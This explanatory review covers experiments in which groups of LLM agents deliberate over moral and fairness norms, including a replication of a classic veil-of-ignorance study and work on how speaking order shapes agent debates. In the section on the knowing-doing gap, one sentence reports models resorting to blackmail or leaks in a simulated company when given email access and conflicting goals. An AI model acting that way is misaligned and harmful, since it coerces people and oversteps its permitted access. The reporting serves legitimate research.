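# Experiments in which AI agents deliberate over norms: how to design them, read them and judge them

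## What these experiments are and what they may be asked to show

In a deliberation experiment with AI agents, researchers put a question of right and wrong, or of fair rules, to a small group of AI systems, let them discuss it and record what they choose. In the common sequence, each agent first gives its judgement in private. The agents then exchange reasons and make a collective choice, usually by vote or consensus. Afterwards, each agent gives a private judgement again. Social scientists have run such sessions with people for decades, but the main studies with AI agents date from 2025 and 2026.

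The agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a written input, called a prompt. On its own, an LLM keeps nothing between replies. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in code, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness gives the model a role, supplies it with a record of what has happened so far, and carries out a limited set of actions such as speaking or voting. The prompt may also contain a persona, a character or background for the agent to adopt. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness enters the output. The same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time at a temperature of zero, and more varied answers at higher settings.

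A norm is a rule or standard about what ought to be done, whether a moral principle or a group's shared rule. A normative choice is a recorded decision between norms, or between actions that different norms support. Agents deliberate when they exchange reasons, after which each may revise its judgement.

An invented case shows the steps. A relief committee has enough fuel for one truck journey to deliver food. Yesterday it promised the food to a hamlet of 20 people, but this morning a camp of 90 reported that it had run out. Three agents run on the same model with the personas of a nurse, a farmer and a retired judge. When the researcher asks them separately, the nurse chooses the camp and the other two choose the hamlet. Over two rounds of discussion, the nurse argues that the people in the hamlet would release the committee from its promise if they knew about the camp. All three then vote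 for the camp. The researcher asks each agent alone once more after the vote, because an agent's private answer can differ from its vote, and this time the judge chooses the hamlet again.

The judgement that the truck should go to the camp because that feeds the most people is utilitarian. It approves an act for producing the most total benefit, even if the act harms someone or breaks a rule. The judgement that the truck should go to the hamlet because a promise must be kept is rule-based, or deontological.

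In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used the full sequence. Their agents ranked four principles for distributing income, discussed them in turns, voted and ranked them again, as students had done in an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used separate agents working alone as their baseline. Groups of two or three copies of the same model then discussed a dilemma for six rounds, and each copy rated the act from 1 to 7 in every round. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

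A first private answer lets the researcher follow one agent from start to finish, but if the harness keeps that answer in the agent's record, it can influence everything that follows. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on LLMs, points out that a model's earlier replies condition its later ones, so some of its consistency comes from the conversation and is not evidence of a lasting trait. A separate baseline avoids this problem, but the researcher can then compare only averages.

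### What sets the method apart

Most research on LLMs and morality resembles a questionnaire, in which a model gives a verdict on one scenario and then moves to the next. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 66 relied on fixed sets of cases. Two placed models in interactive scenarios, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. A deliberation study yields a transcript, a group decision and a measure of change as well as the verdicts, but it also has more parts that can go wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that small variations in one agent's output spread through the rest of the discussion. A difference between groups and single agents may also come from the discussion, the rules for taking turns, or the extra computation that several agents use.

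Engineers also make LLMs debate to get facts right. The questions in those debates have known answers, as arithmetic problems do, so the debate has worked if the final answer is correct more often. The relief committee has no known answer to check its verdicts against, so we can't tell from the record whether the two agents who changed their verdicts improved them.

The word "deliberative" is also used for training methods. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a single model to reason over written safety rules before it replies. It involves no group and changes the model, whereas the experiments described here normally leave the model unchanged. Other systems help people deliberate. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", for example, drafts statements that a group of human participants might agree on, and only the participants' views count.

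### Three purposes

Some researchers want agents to stand in for human subjects. Deck and colleagues review the results so far, which come from experiments on individuals. One team used AI personas to retest 133 findings from marketing research and reproduced 76% of the main effects and 68% of the interaction effects (cases where one factor changes the influence of another). Another team reran 156 experiments from psychology and management and reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. Groups pose a further difficulty because people bring different knowledge to a discussion and make different mistakes, while copies of one model largely do not. Lin cites work in which LLM agents reproduced human behaviour in bargaining games but not the wisdom of crowds (the tendency of many independent guesses to average out near the truth), because they behaved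 as a single body of knowledge.

For researchers studying the models themselves, a difference from human results is a finding rather than a failure. Deck and colleagues cite a study of economic choice in which prompts in Spanish and French produced more human-like loss aversion than prompts in English and Chinese.

The remaining purpose is to learn how groups of agents will behave once people delegate decisions to them. Keshmirian and colleagues imagine a group of clinical agents that grows more willing than any single agent to sacrifice a patient for the greater good. Testing one model at a time would miss this. For this purpose, the laboratory group must resemble the one in use, but it hardly matters whether people behave the same way. Deck and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far experimental results carry over to applied settings.

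### What a result may be used to claim

Suppose the researcher runs the relief committee 50 times and the truck goes to the camp in 38 of them. That count might appear in support of any of these claims, in rising order of strength:

1. This set-up gives this distribution of answers.
2. The model has a stable tendency to favour the greater number.
3. The tendency carries over to action, so that an agent in charge of real trucks would send them the same way.
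4. The choice rests on the reasons given, here the argument about releasing the committee from its promise.
5. The model holds the value: it cares, in some sense that needs spelling out, about helping the most people.

These are ordered by ambition, but each does not always build on the one before it. For example, a researcher could show that an argument drives the vote and still know nothing about trucks.

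The main difference between the modest claims and the bold ones is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Lin treats it as an argument from evidence for a particular interpretation of a score. A scale validated on people does not stay valid when an LLM fills it in, because a new kind of respondent changes what the score could mean. A stable score is not enough either. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives a stable reading, the highest on its scale, but that reading is little guide to the water's temperature. In deliberation studies the problem extends to the procedure, because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, words such as "discussion" and "collective decision-making" carry human connotations that may not fit a simulation.

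The claim about the distribution requires the least evidence, but it is still easy to overstate. It needs repeated runs and a full report of the model version, prompts, temperature, speaking order and stopping rule. Lin explains that runs in fresh sessions can count as draws from one model's range of outputs under one set-up, but that they are not independent in the way different people are. Treating fifty committees made from one model as a sample from a wider population of committees will make the results seem far more certain than they are. An update to the model can also make the finding out of date.

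A stable tendency has to survive changes that make no moral difference, and apparent tendencies often don't. Earlier work had reported that GPT models preferred to save more lives and to spare humans over animals. Lin describes a later test in which researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. For the relief committee, the researcher would have to reword the story, swap the order of the options and change the personas, then see whether the camp still wins. Even if the answers are consistent, the model may be repeating a familiar text if the dilemma, or one much like it, was in the training data (what researchers call contamination).

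To test the claim about action, researchers have to watch agents act, because verdicts are a poor substitute. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a practical companion to Lin's review, reports that scores on personality and attitude questionnaires also often fail to predict what a model does in interactive tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could state that two players with opposed preferences should take turns, but did not take turns when it played. In another, models that do well on ordinary safety tests resorted in some runs to blackmail or leaks when they had email access and conflicting goals in a simulated company.

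The gap does not always appear, though. One test measured the emotional slant of a model's word associations instead of asking the model about itself, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. Some of the failures may therefore come from the questionnaires. In a *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities ask for evidence of moral competence as well as good moral performance.

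A transcript cannot establish that agents changed their verdicts because of the reasons given, even if it is full of reasons. The farmer and the judge may have switched because of the nurse's argument, or because of conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt a verdict because others have given it. To tell these apart, the researcher has to remove the argument and leave the nurse's verdict, or replace the argument with a bad one, and count the switches again. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), which compares the reasons of people and LLMs, calls a model's reasons "expressed moral grounds", which people can inspect and contest, and does not treat them as causes of the verdict.

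The remaining claim is that the model holds a value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 242 questionnaire items to 106 models in many contexts, with about 1,240 queries for each item and model and about 31.8 million in all. It turned the answers into scores on ten dimensions of human values. Data like these can show how answers are distributed and how much context changes them, but more queries of the same kind will not show what the scores measure. Lin cites a strict standard, under which a score measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score.

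Research on a different capacity gives some idea of what would count as evidence that a model holds a value. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of two small models that read stories in which a character believes something false. The researchers found directions in the models' internal activity from which they could read the character's belief separately from the true state of affairs. Pushing the activity along those directions changed the models' answers, including on tasks the researchers had not used to find the directions. For a comparable result about a value, researchers would have to find something inside the model that tracks, say, concern for the greater number, alter it, and show that the model's votes and actions change together across unrelated cases. People could still dispute whether "holds" is the right word. Lin would prefer researchers to define computational analogues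 of human attributes, concepts that serve the same explanatory purpose without assuming a human-like mechanism.

### From agreement to correctness

None of the five claims is that the truck ought to go to the camp, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the agents' agreement. Agreement among several parties who have heard the arguments is some evidence that they are right when they could have erred independently. Copies of one model very likely share errors because they share their training, so a unanimous vote among them may add little to one copy's answer.

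The verdict can also depend on the size of the group. In all six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested, agents found it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others when they were in groups than when they worked alone. If agreement made a norm right, adding a second copy of the same model to the conversation would make the same harm more justified.

In some moral theories, what is right depends on agreement. John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold under them. But in his theory the agreement has authority because of the terms on which the parties meet and because they represent free and equal persons who must live with the result. Deck and colleagues' agents played for symbolic payoffs. Their vote is useful evidence of what a model produces when a prompt describes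 Rawls's situation, but it does not bind anybody.

A related practice judges models by how closely they agree with people. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 scored models against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts, while ten asked whether a verdict was at least reasonable. An agreement score is harmless as a description, but it becomes a problem when people take a high score to certify that a model is morally adequate. Deck and colleagues object that this derives an "ought" from an "is", since an act isn't permissible just because most people judge it to be. Reasonable people also disagree on many questions, so no single answer to those should be the standard.

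Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the objection precise by separating two tasks. The first is to predict, for a moral question *q*, the distribution *P(j | q, π)* of the judgements *j* that a population *π* would give. The second is to take a question and a moral theory *T* and produce a judgement, with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of *T* and the relevant features of the case. Success at either does not imply success at the other. A model might predict exactly what share of people would send the truck to the camp but be unable to derive that verdict from any principle. It might also validly derive that the promise settles the matter, and so contradict the majority. Kierans and colleagues argue that treating a score on the prediction task as evidence of the ability to apply principles is a failure of construct validity.

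In a study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 88% to 89% of 500 moral test items, but their reasons differed. One item asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, the annotators most often chose the label "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

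When annotators and models picked the moral principles behind these verdicts, the models' choices overlapped with the annotators' by 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as the annotators' choices overlapped with each other (0.265). The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the models differ from the annotators. The consistent shift in which reasons the models favoured is better evidence.

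The mildest defense of human benchmarks is that agreement is evidence but not proof, and that a model that rejects what nearly everyone accepts in an easy case has more likely misread the case than discovered a moral truth. Machidon and colleagues likewise use the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth, and call agreement useful but insufficient. A defender can also ask models to match the whole spread of human opinion instead of the majority view. This answers the complaint about disagreement by keeping minority views in sight, but it is still a prediction task in Kierans and colleagues' terms. It also leaves open whose opinions to collect. The annotators in the toll-booth study, for example, were five people with a broadly Central European background.

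A stronger reply starts from what a norm is. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a theory in which social order depends on a shared classification of behaviour as punishable or not, where punishment includes mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as force. On this theory, an agent that works among people needs to track what the community around it punishes. Comparing its judgements with human ones therefore seems the right test of whether it knows a group's shared rules. The comparison does not test moral principles, because a community can punish what is harmless and tolerate what is cruel. The essay also argues that norms keep shifting as people respond to one another and that no fixed record of values will capture them. This counts against most existing benchmarks, because a set of majority labels is a fixed record. What people tell a researcher they disapprove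 of may also differ from what they punish.

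## Adapting a human experiment: agents choose a principle of fairness

Researchers can find out which norms people accept, and not only which they profess, by letting the norm they choose determine their pay. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, did this with groups of five university students, who had to agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would get. Deck and colleagues rebuilt the experiment for AI agents and published an itemized list of their changes. Comparing the two studies shows how much of a human experiment can be kept when AI agents take part instead, and how much the researcher has to invent.

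### The experiment with students

A session began with a booklet that described four principles:

- Maximizing the floor selects the distribution in which the poorest people have the highest income.
- Maximizing the average selects the distribution with the highest average income, and so the highest total, whoever receives it.
- Maximizing the average with a floor constraint does the same, but only among distributions that guarantee everyone a minimum income. Whoever chooses this principle has to name the minimum.
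- Maximizing the average with a range constraint does the same among distributions in which the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit, which the chooser again has to name.

The students ranked the principles and rated how sure they were on a five-point scale. They then worked through an example with four possible distributions of yearly income.

| Income class (share of people) | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
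|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the floor selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $14,000 rules out distributions 1 and 2 and selects distribution 3, which has the higher average of the remaining two. A range constraint of $15,000 selects distribution 2. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 lowers the average income by $900 and raises the income of the poorest by $2,000.

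The students had to pass a short test on the principles before they could continue. They then ranked the principles again and played four practice rounds for money. In each round, a student chose a principle, which selected one of four new distributions, and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student to an income class and showed what people in that class would have received under the other principles. The researchers paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. One sample slip puts the student in the lowest class, where maximizing the average pays 60 cents and maximizing the floor pays $1.30. After the four rounds, the students ranked the principles a third time.

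The five students next had to choose one principle together. They knew that the stakes were much higher than in the practice rounds, but not what the possible distributions looked like. They had to talk for at least five minutes, talked for about 25 on average, and could propose their own principles. Once all five had agreed by secret ballot to stop talking, they voted on the principles two at a time, again in secret. The group adopted a principle only if all five preferred it to every alternative. The researchers then placed each student at random in an income class of a distribution that fitted the principle. If the group adopted no principle, the researchers also chose the distribution at random. At the end, each student ranked the principles a fourth time.

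### What the veil of ignorance does

No student knew which class she would land in, so each had a reason to care about every class. A student who knew she would land in the top class could have argued for whatever paid that class best. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this to sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose, so that the cutter cuts evenly out of self-interest.

Rawls's veil of ignorance works on the same idea but hides far more. His imagined parties do not know their talents, their social class or even what they consider a good life. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed a similar device and reached a different answer. Suppose a society has *n* positions with incomes *x₁* to *xₙ*, and the chooser is equally likely to end up in any of them. Harsanyi's chooser picks the distribution with the highest expected value,

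(1/*n*) · [*u*(*x₁*) + … + *u*(*xₙ*)],

where *u*(*x*) measures how much an income of *x* is worth to the person who has it. Rawls's chooser looks only at the smallest of the incomes and picks the distribution in which it is largest. Both choosers are equally ignorant. They disagree because Rawls expects people in this position to guard against the worst outcome above all, while Harsanyi lets good outcomes make up for bad ones. As Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out, not knowing who you will be does not by itself give priority to the worst-off.

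Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected real groups to choose neither philosopher's principle. They drew on a game theory result by Roger Howe and John Roemer, which implies that moderately cautious people behind a veil would settle on a floor constraint. In the basic version, 23 of the 34 groups did so, two chose the range constraint, one chose the highest average, one chose the highest floor, and seven reached no agreement. One student, who wanted to be rich, added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." The researchers also ran versions with larger stakes, with losses instead of gains, without any mention of justice, and with a task in which students earned the income to be shared. Across all versions, 63 of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose the floor constraint and only one chose to maximize the floor.

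Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the floor constraint has a claim to be the fair principle, because people converged on it while reasoning impartially. That argument fails if the students' own circumstances influenced their choice despite the veil, so the researchers checked whether backgrounds and attitudes predicted which principle a group chose. They found no significant link, although the Polish students differed from the North Americans in age, in attitudes to risk and in how they paid for university. But the Polish groups set a higher floor, averaging $19,733, while the averages at the three North American sites lay between $10,269 and $11,272. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute this difference to ordinary bargaining over an amount, but it still means that the veil screened out less than the agreement on a principle suggests.

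### Translating the experiment for agents

Deck and colleagues call their method NormCoRe, and they treat replication as translation. They match four layers of a human study with four layers of an AI study:

- The living individual becomes the foundation model, the trained LLM before anyone gives it a role. What a person has learned and lived through corresponds to what the model absorbed in training (the "cognitive" analogy).
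- The human subject becomes an agent, with a persona, a memory, a language and a temperature (the "ontological" analogy).
- The group becomes a multi-agent system, with rules about who speaks when and who sees what (the "interactional" analogy).
- The intervention, meaning whatever the experimenter does to the subjects, becomes a workflow of prompts, tasks and payoffs (the "interventional" analogy).

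The method has four steps. The researcher lists what the original study measured and by what procedures, builds a counterpart for each item at the right layer, gives a reason for each counterpart, and then varies the choices to see whether the results change. As part of the reason, the researcher has to say whether a feature is a literal translation or an explicitation. The income tables, for example, are a literal translation because the prompts contained the same information. An explicitation spells out something that a human study can leave unsaid. For example, agents need code to remember what someone said a minute ago and to notice when a conversation is winding down, which students do without being told.

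| Feature | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cash | A bank balance shown in the prompt |
| Memory | Their own | Notes the agent manages itself, up to a length limit, plus a shared record of the discussion |
| Discussion | Free talk for at least five minutes | Turns in random order, up to ten rounds by default |
| Calling a vote | Arises from the conversation | The program asks in every round and then seeks confirmation |
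| Voting | Spoken agreement, then secret ballots | A two-stage secret ballot that the program validates |
| Private thought | Unrecorded | A prompt in each round for a private assessment of strategy |
| New principles | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Questions to the experimenter | Allowed | Not possible |
| Test of understanding | Required | Left out |

Deck and colleagues list 27 features and class only three as literal. One of these is replacing students with LLM-based agents, which is an odd label because this is the biggest change in the study. The scheme also has no category for omissions, so the missing test, the missing questions and the ban on new principles all count as explicitation. The team argues that the prompts already ensure understanding. That is a weak reason to drop the test, because a researcher needs to know whether an agent can tell which distribution a principle selects,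 and asking takes almost no effort. The team has a better reason for the ban, which is that no new principle emerged from the original study. Even so, three of the student groups that worked for their income combined a floor with a range constraint, which the agents could not do.

A fixed menu can change what a model appears to value. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among people with different tastes, using problems that human respondents had already answered. People often chose the division that left everyone as equally well off as possible. The models rarely did so when they had to work out a division themselves, but when asked to pick the fairest from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. The study tested models individually, without a veil of ignorance, so it does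 not predict what Deck and colleagues' agents would have chosen without a fixed menu. It does suggest that having only four options to choose from is an important part of the finding about those agents.

### Are AI groups more uniform than human ones?

For the main comparison, Deck and colleagues ran 33 groups on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and told the agents to behave like college students. They set the temperature to zero, a random value up to 1, or a random value up to 1.5. Additional groups used other models or languages.

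| Groups | Total | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with floor | Average with range | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI, main comparison | 33 | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 33 | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 33 | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents in English | 34 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents in Mandarin | 34 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
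| Agents in Spanish | 34 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main comparison, 88% of AI groups and 68% of student groups chose the floor constraint. Deck and colleagues conclude that agents and people favour the same principle but that AI groups are more homogeneous.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap this large if the two populations did not differ. Put all 67 groups in one pile, 52 of which chose the floor constraint, and deal 33 of them at random into a heap labelled "AI". The probability that exactly *k* of the 33 chose the floor constraint is

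*P*(*k*) = C(52, *k*) · C(15, 33 − *k*) / C(67, 33),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. Adding *P*(*k*) for 29 and above gives 0.044. The equally or more improbable results in the other direction, 22 and below, add 0.033. The total is p = 0.077, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The two populations may still differ, but these counts do not establish it.

The student figure is also less comparable than it looks. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that all seven groups without an agreement were Polish, and that the sessions in Poland had inadvertently followed different rules. Experimenters there asked students to stop and vote after five minutes, and ended the session if the vote failed. In North America, groups could keep talking after failing to agree, and every group that needed unanimity eventually reached it.

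Without the seven Polish groups, 23 of 27 student groups (85%) chose the floor constraint, compared with 88% of the AI groups (Fisher's test, p = 1). It would be fairer still to drop the AI groups that failed to agree as well, which leaves 29 of 30 AI groups against 23 of 27 student groups (p = 0.18). Both corrections are imperfect because they keep the Polish groups that happened to agree within five minutes. The North American groups don't have this problem, and all 14 of them chose the floor constraint in the book's comparison of the two regions under the basic conditions. Students who had time to finish their discussion were therefore about as uniform as the agents, and they failed to agree less often.

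Deck and colleagues have other evidence for uniformity. After the discussion, the agents' individual rankings moved closer to the group's choice than the students' rankings did. The students had less far to go, since their average score for the floor constraint, on a scale where first place counts 30, was already 24.2 before the group decision and rose to 26.0 after it, across all versions. The agents did converge more, but an agent that ranks the principles again may have the discussion in its prompt or its notes, while a student has to remember it.

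The label "floor constraint" also covers a wide range of rules, depending on where the floor is set. With a floor of zero, it is the same as maximizing the average. With a floor at or above the highest achievable level, it selects the same distribution as maximizing the floor, as one of the students noticed. The student groups' floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. The published counts for the agents include the principle but not the amount, so they don't show how closely the 29 groups agreed with one another.

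### Which AI?

With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximize the floor, the principle that students almost never adopted. With US models, 4 of 33 did. The same calculation, with 18 such choices among 66 groups, gives p = 0.012. There are reasons for caution in reading this as a national difference. It is the largest of the five differences between the two rows, and a standard correction for picking among five outcomes raises p to about 0.06. The test also treats the groups as independent, but they are not, because they are built from the same few models. Most importantly, "Chinese" means three models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu's ChatGLM line and Alibaba's Qwen line) and "US" means another three (one from OpenAI and two from xAI). The counts pool each set of three, so a single model could have produced most of the 14.

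The evidence is much stronger for a more modest claim, that the choice of model matters. None of the 33 groups in the main comparison, which ran on Gemini, chose to maximize the floor, whereas 14 of the other 33 did (p ≈ 0.00002). Testing whether a model's country of origin matters would take many more models from each country.

Language also affected agreement, with the same set of models and the same persona. In Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English (p = 0.006). The Spanish-language agents began with more varied rankings and stayed more varied throughout. Of the 19 Spanish-language groups that did agree, 17 chose the floor constraint, so the language seems to have hindered agreement more than it changed the favoured principle. The sessions in Poland suggest also testing a limit longer than ten rounds, since "no agreement" only means no agreement by the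 deadline and some groups may just have needed more time.

The floor constraint comes first in every row of the table, but this does not show that AI in general prefers it. With the Chinese models it leads by a single group. Its share ranges from 45% to 88% depending on choices that have no counterpart in the student experiment, and the nine models all date from 2025 and have since been superseded. Any claim about a preference has to name the model and the language, and should allow for the possibility that the models had read about the well-known 1992 result.

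### A veil with nothing behind it

The students chose a principle behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what income they would receive. For the agents, the income is a number that the program adds to a line in a prompt. An agent cannot spend it and is no worse off without it. In the student experiment, ignorance turned self-interest into concern for everyone, but it cannot have that effect on an agent with no self-interest. Such an agent is closer to the "ideal observer", another old device in ethics, who judges fairly because the outcome does not affect him. Frohlich and Oppenheimer set that device aside because no real person could fill the role.

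Neuman thinks an LLM might come closer than a person to filling the role of someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A rich person who reasons behind the veil still draws on a lifetime of being rich. An LLM has no inherited wealth, citizenship or childhood, but it has learned from the writing of people in very many positions, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". He warns that a model may average the opinions in its training text, adopt the outlook of the institutions that dominate that text, or repeat the language of rights and inclusion that its developers rewarded. Even a view from everywhere would not give an LLM's choice the authority of Rawls's agreement, whose parties have to live with the result.

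On the other hand, the students did not have much at stake either. When asked whether the money was enough to affect their choices, the North Americans answered, on average, exactly "neither agree nor disagree", and the Polish students leaned towards disagreement. Raising the stakes made little difference, as 6 of 8 groups still chose the floor constraint. The framing of the stakes may have mattered more. In one version, the researchers credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. They expected this to draw attention to the floor, but 5 of 16 groups maximized the average and none maximized the floor.

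Models can also respond to a stake that is only described in the prompt. Hosseini and Khanna found that all four of their models changed their divisions when the prompt made them one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly. So the symbolic payoffs may have affected the agents' choices. An experiment could test this by removing the payoffs from one set of groups. It could also test the effect of the veil by telling each agent in another set its income class before the vote. If agents who know they will be rich choose the floor constraint as often as agents who do not know their class, the veil did not produce the choice. Deck and colleagues did not run these versions. Neuman's study makes a related comparison without groups, giving moral dilemmas to people, base models (trained only to continue text) and fine-tuned models, with and without Rawlsian limits on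 what the judge knows about identities.

Deck and colleagues reply that any divergence between agents and people is an "informative signal", because it tests how far a theory about human choice extends to a very different kind of chooser. But a divergence is informative only if researchers can trace it to a cause, and some two dozen features changed between the students and the agents. Any one of them could explain a difference or hide one. The English and Spanish groups differed only in language, so comparisons among AI groups are better evidence than the comparison with people.

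### Choosing the translation to suit the result

So many open choices also let a researcher try several translations and publish the one that gives the desired answer, an abuse that Deck and colleagues call translation hacking. Their own counts show how easily a team could do this while reporting its results truthfully. A team hoping to show that AI shares the human sense of fairness could run Gemini in English. One that wanted AI to look more egalitarian than people could use the three Chinese models, and one that wanted to show that agents cannot settle moral questions could run its groups in Spanish.

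To guard against this, Deck and colleagues ask researchers to document and justify every choice and to test whether the results depend on it, and they have published their own code and prompts. Documentation helps readers question the choices behind a published run, but it doesn't reveal which settings someone tried and dropped. To disclose those, researchers would have to register their choices before the first run, or run every reasonable combination and report them all. In their own tests, Deck and colleagues varied the model, the language and the temperature. They did not vary the turn-taking, the ten-round limit or the voting procedure, although they cite research in which the speaking order and when the debate ended were decisive for what a group of agents concluded.

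## Setting the format of the discussion

The rules of a discussion alone can change its outcome. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models debate the same dilemmas under two speaking orders. GPT-4.1 was the least likely of the three to change its judgment under one order and the most likely to conform under the other.

The dilemmas came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The agents chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out essential information. Each debate ended when the agents agreed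 or after four rounds. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, called GPT, Claude and Gemini below.

### Who speaks when

In the parallel format, all agents answer at once, read one another's answers and then answer again. In the sequential format, they take turns, and each reads the earlier speakers' answers before giving its own.

The parallel format gives nobody a head start, and its first round doubles as a private baseline. These are the results for pairs of models, with changes of verdict as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas:

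| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas, and GPT changed its verdict on six of them.

The sequential format is closer to conversation and usually settles sooner, but the order of speakers can decide the result. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT second, but only 40% did when GPT spoke first. In the parallel format, the two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas without seeing each other's answers. Compared with that baseline, GPT moved towards the answer it had just read, while Claude seems to have moved away from it, though the different wording of the sequential prompt may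 have changed Claude's answers instead. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed at once in about 90% of debates, whichever model spoke first.

With three speakers, the effects depend on the order of all three. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, GPT steered over 70% of dilemmas to its preferred verdict, that the other party was at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

When the first speaker sways the others, the transcript looks like easy agreement, because the discussion ends in the first round and the later verdicts match the first. If the nurse always opens the relief committee's discussion, the researcher can't tell whether the committee favours the camp or just follows its first speaker. To find out, the researcher can run every speaking order, or at least collect a private verdict from each agent before anyone speaks. Letting a moderator choose the order adds another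 influence. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that when human groups divided money among charities, an LLM facilitator shifted some allocations by up to 5.5 percentage points without increasing agreement.

### Inertia and conformity in one formula

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarize all this in a statistical model. It gives each possible verdict *v* a score, for model *m* judging dilemma *d* in round *r*:

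score(*v*) = *θ*(*m*, *v*) + *φ*(*d*, *v*) + *α*(*m*) · *same*(*v*) + *γ*prev(*m*) · *n*prev(*v*) + *γ*within(*m*) · *n*within(*v*)

- *θ* is the model's baseline preference for the verdict, whatever the dilemma. GPT, for instance, blamed the other party in about 80% of its first answers.
- *φ* is the dilemma effect, the pull of this particular story towards the verdict.
- *α* is inertia. *same*(*v*) equals 1 if the model gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise.
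- *γ*prev is conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by the number of times the verdict came up in them.
- *γ*within is conformity within the round, multiplied by the number of agents who have already given the verdict in the current round. In the parallel format that number is always zero.

The probability of a verdict is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all five verdicts. The scores are on a log-odds scale, so adding 2.12 to one verdict's score multiplies its odds against any other verdict by exp(2.12), or about 8.3.

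| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 |
| Claude | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Gemini | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 |

Suppose a dilemma has only two plausible verdicts, and GPT's baseline and the dilemma effect together give "the other party is at fault" a score of 1 and "the poster is at fault" a score of 0. If GPT speaks first, it blames the poster with probability exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(1)] = 1 / 3.72, or 27%.

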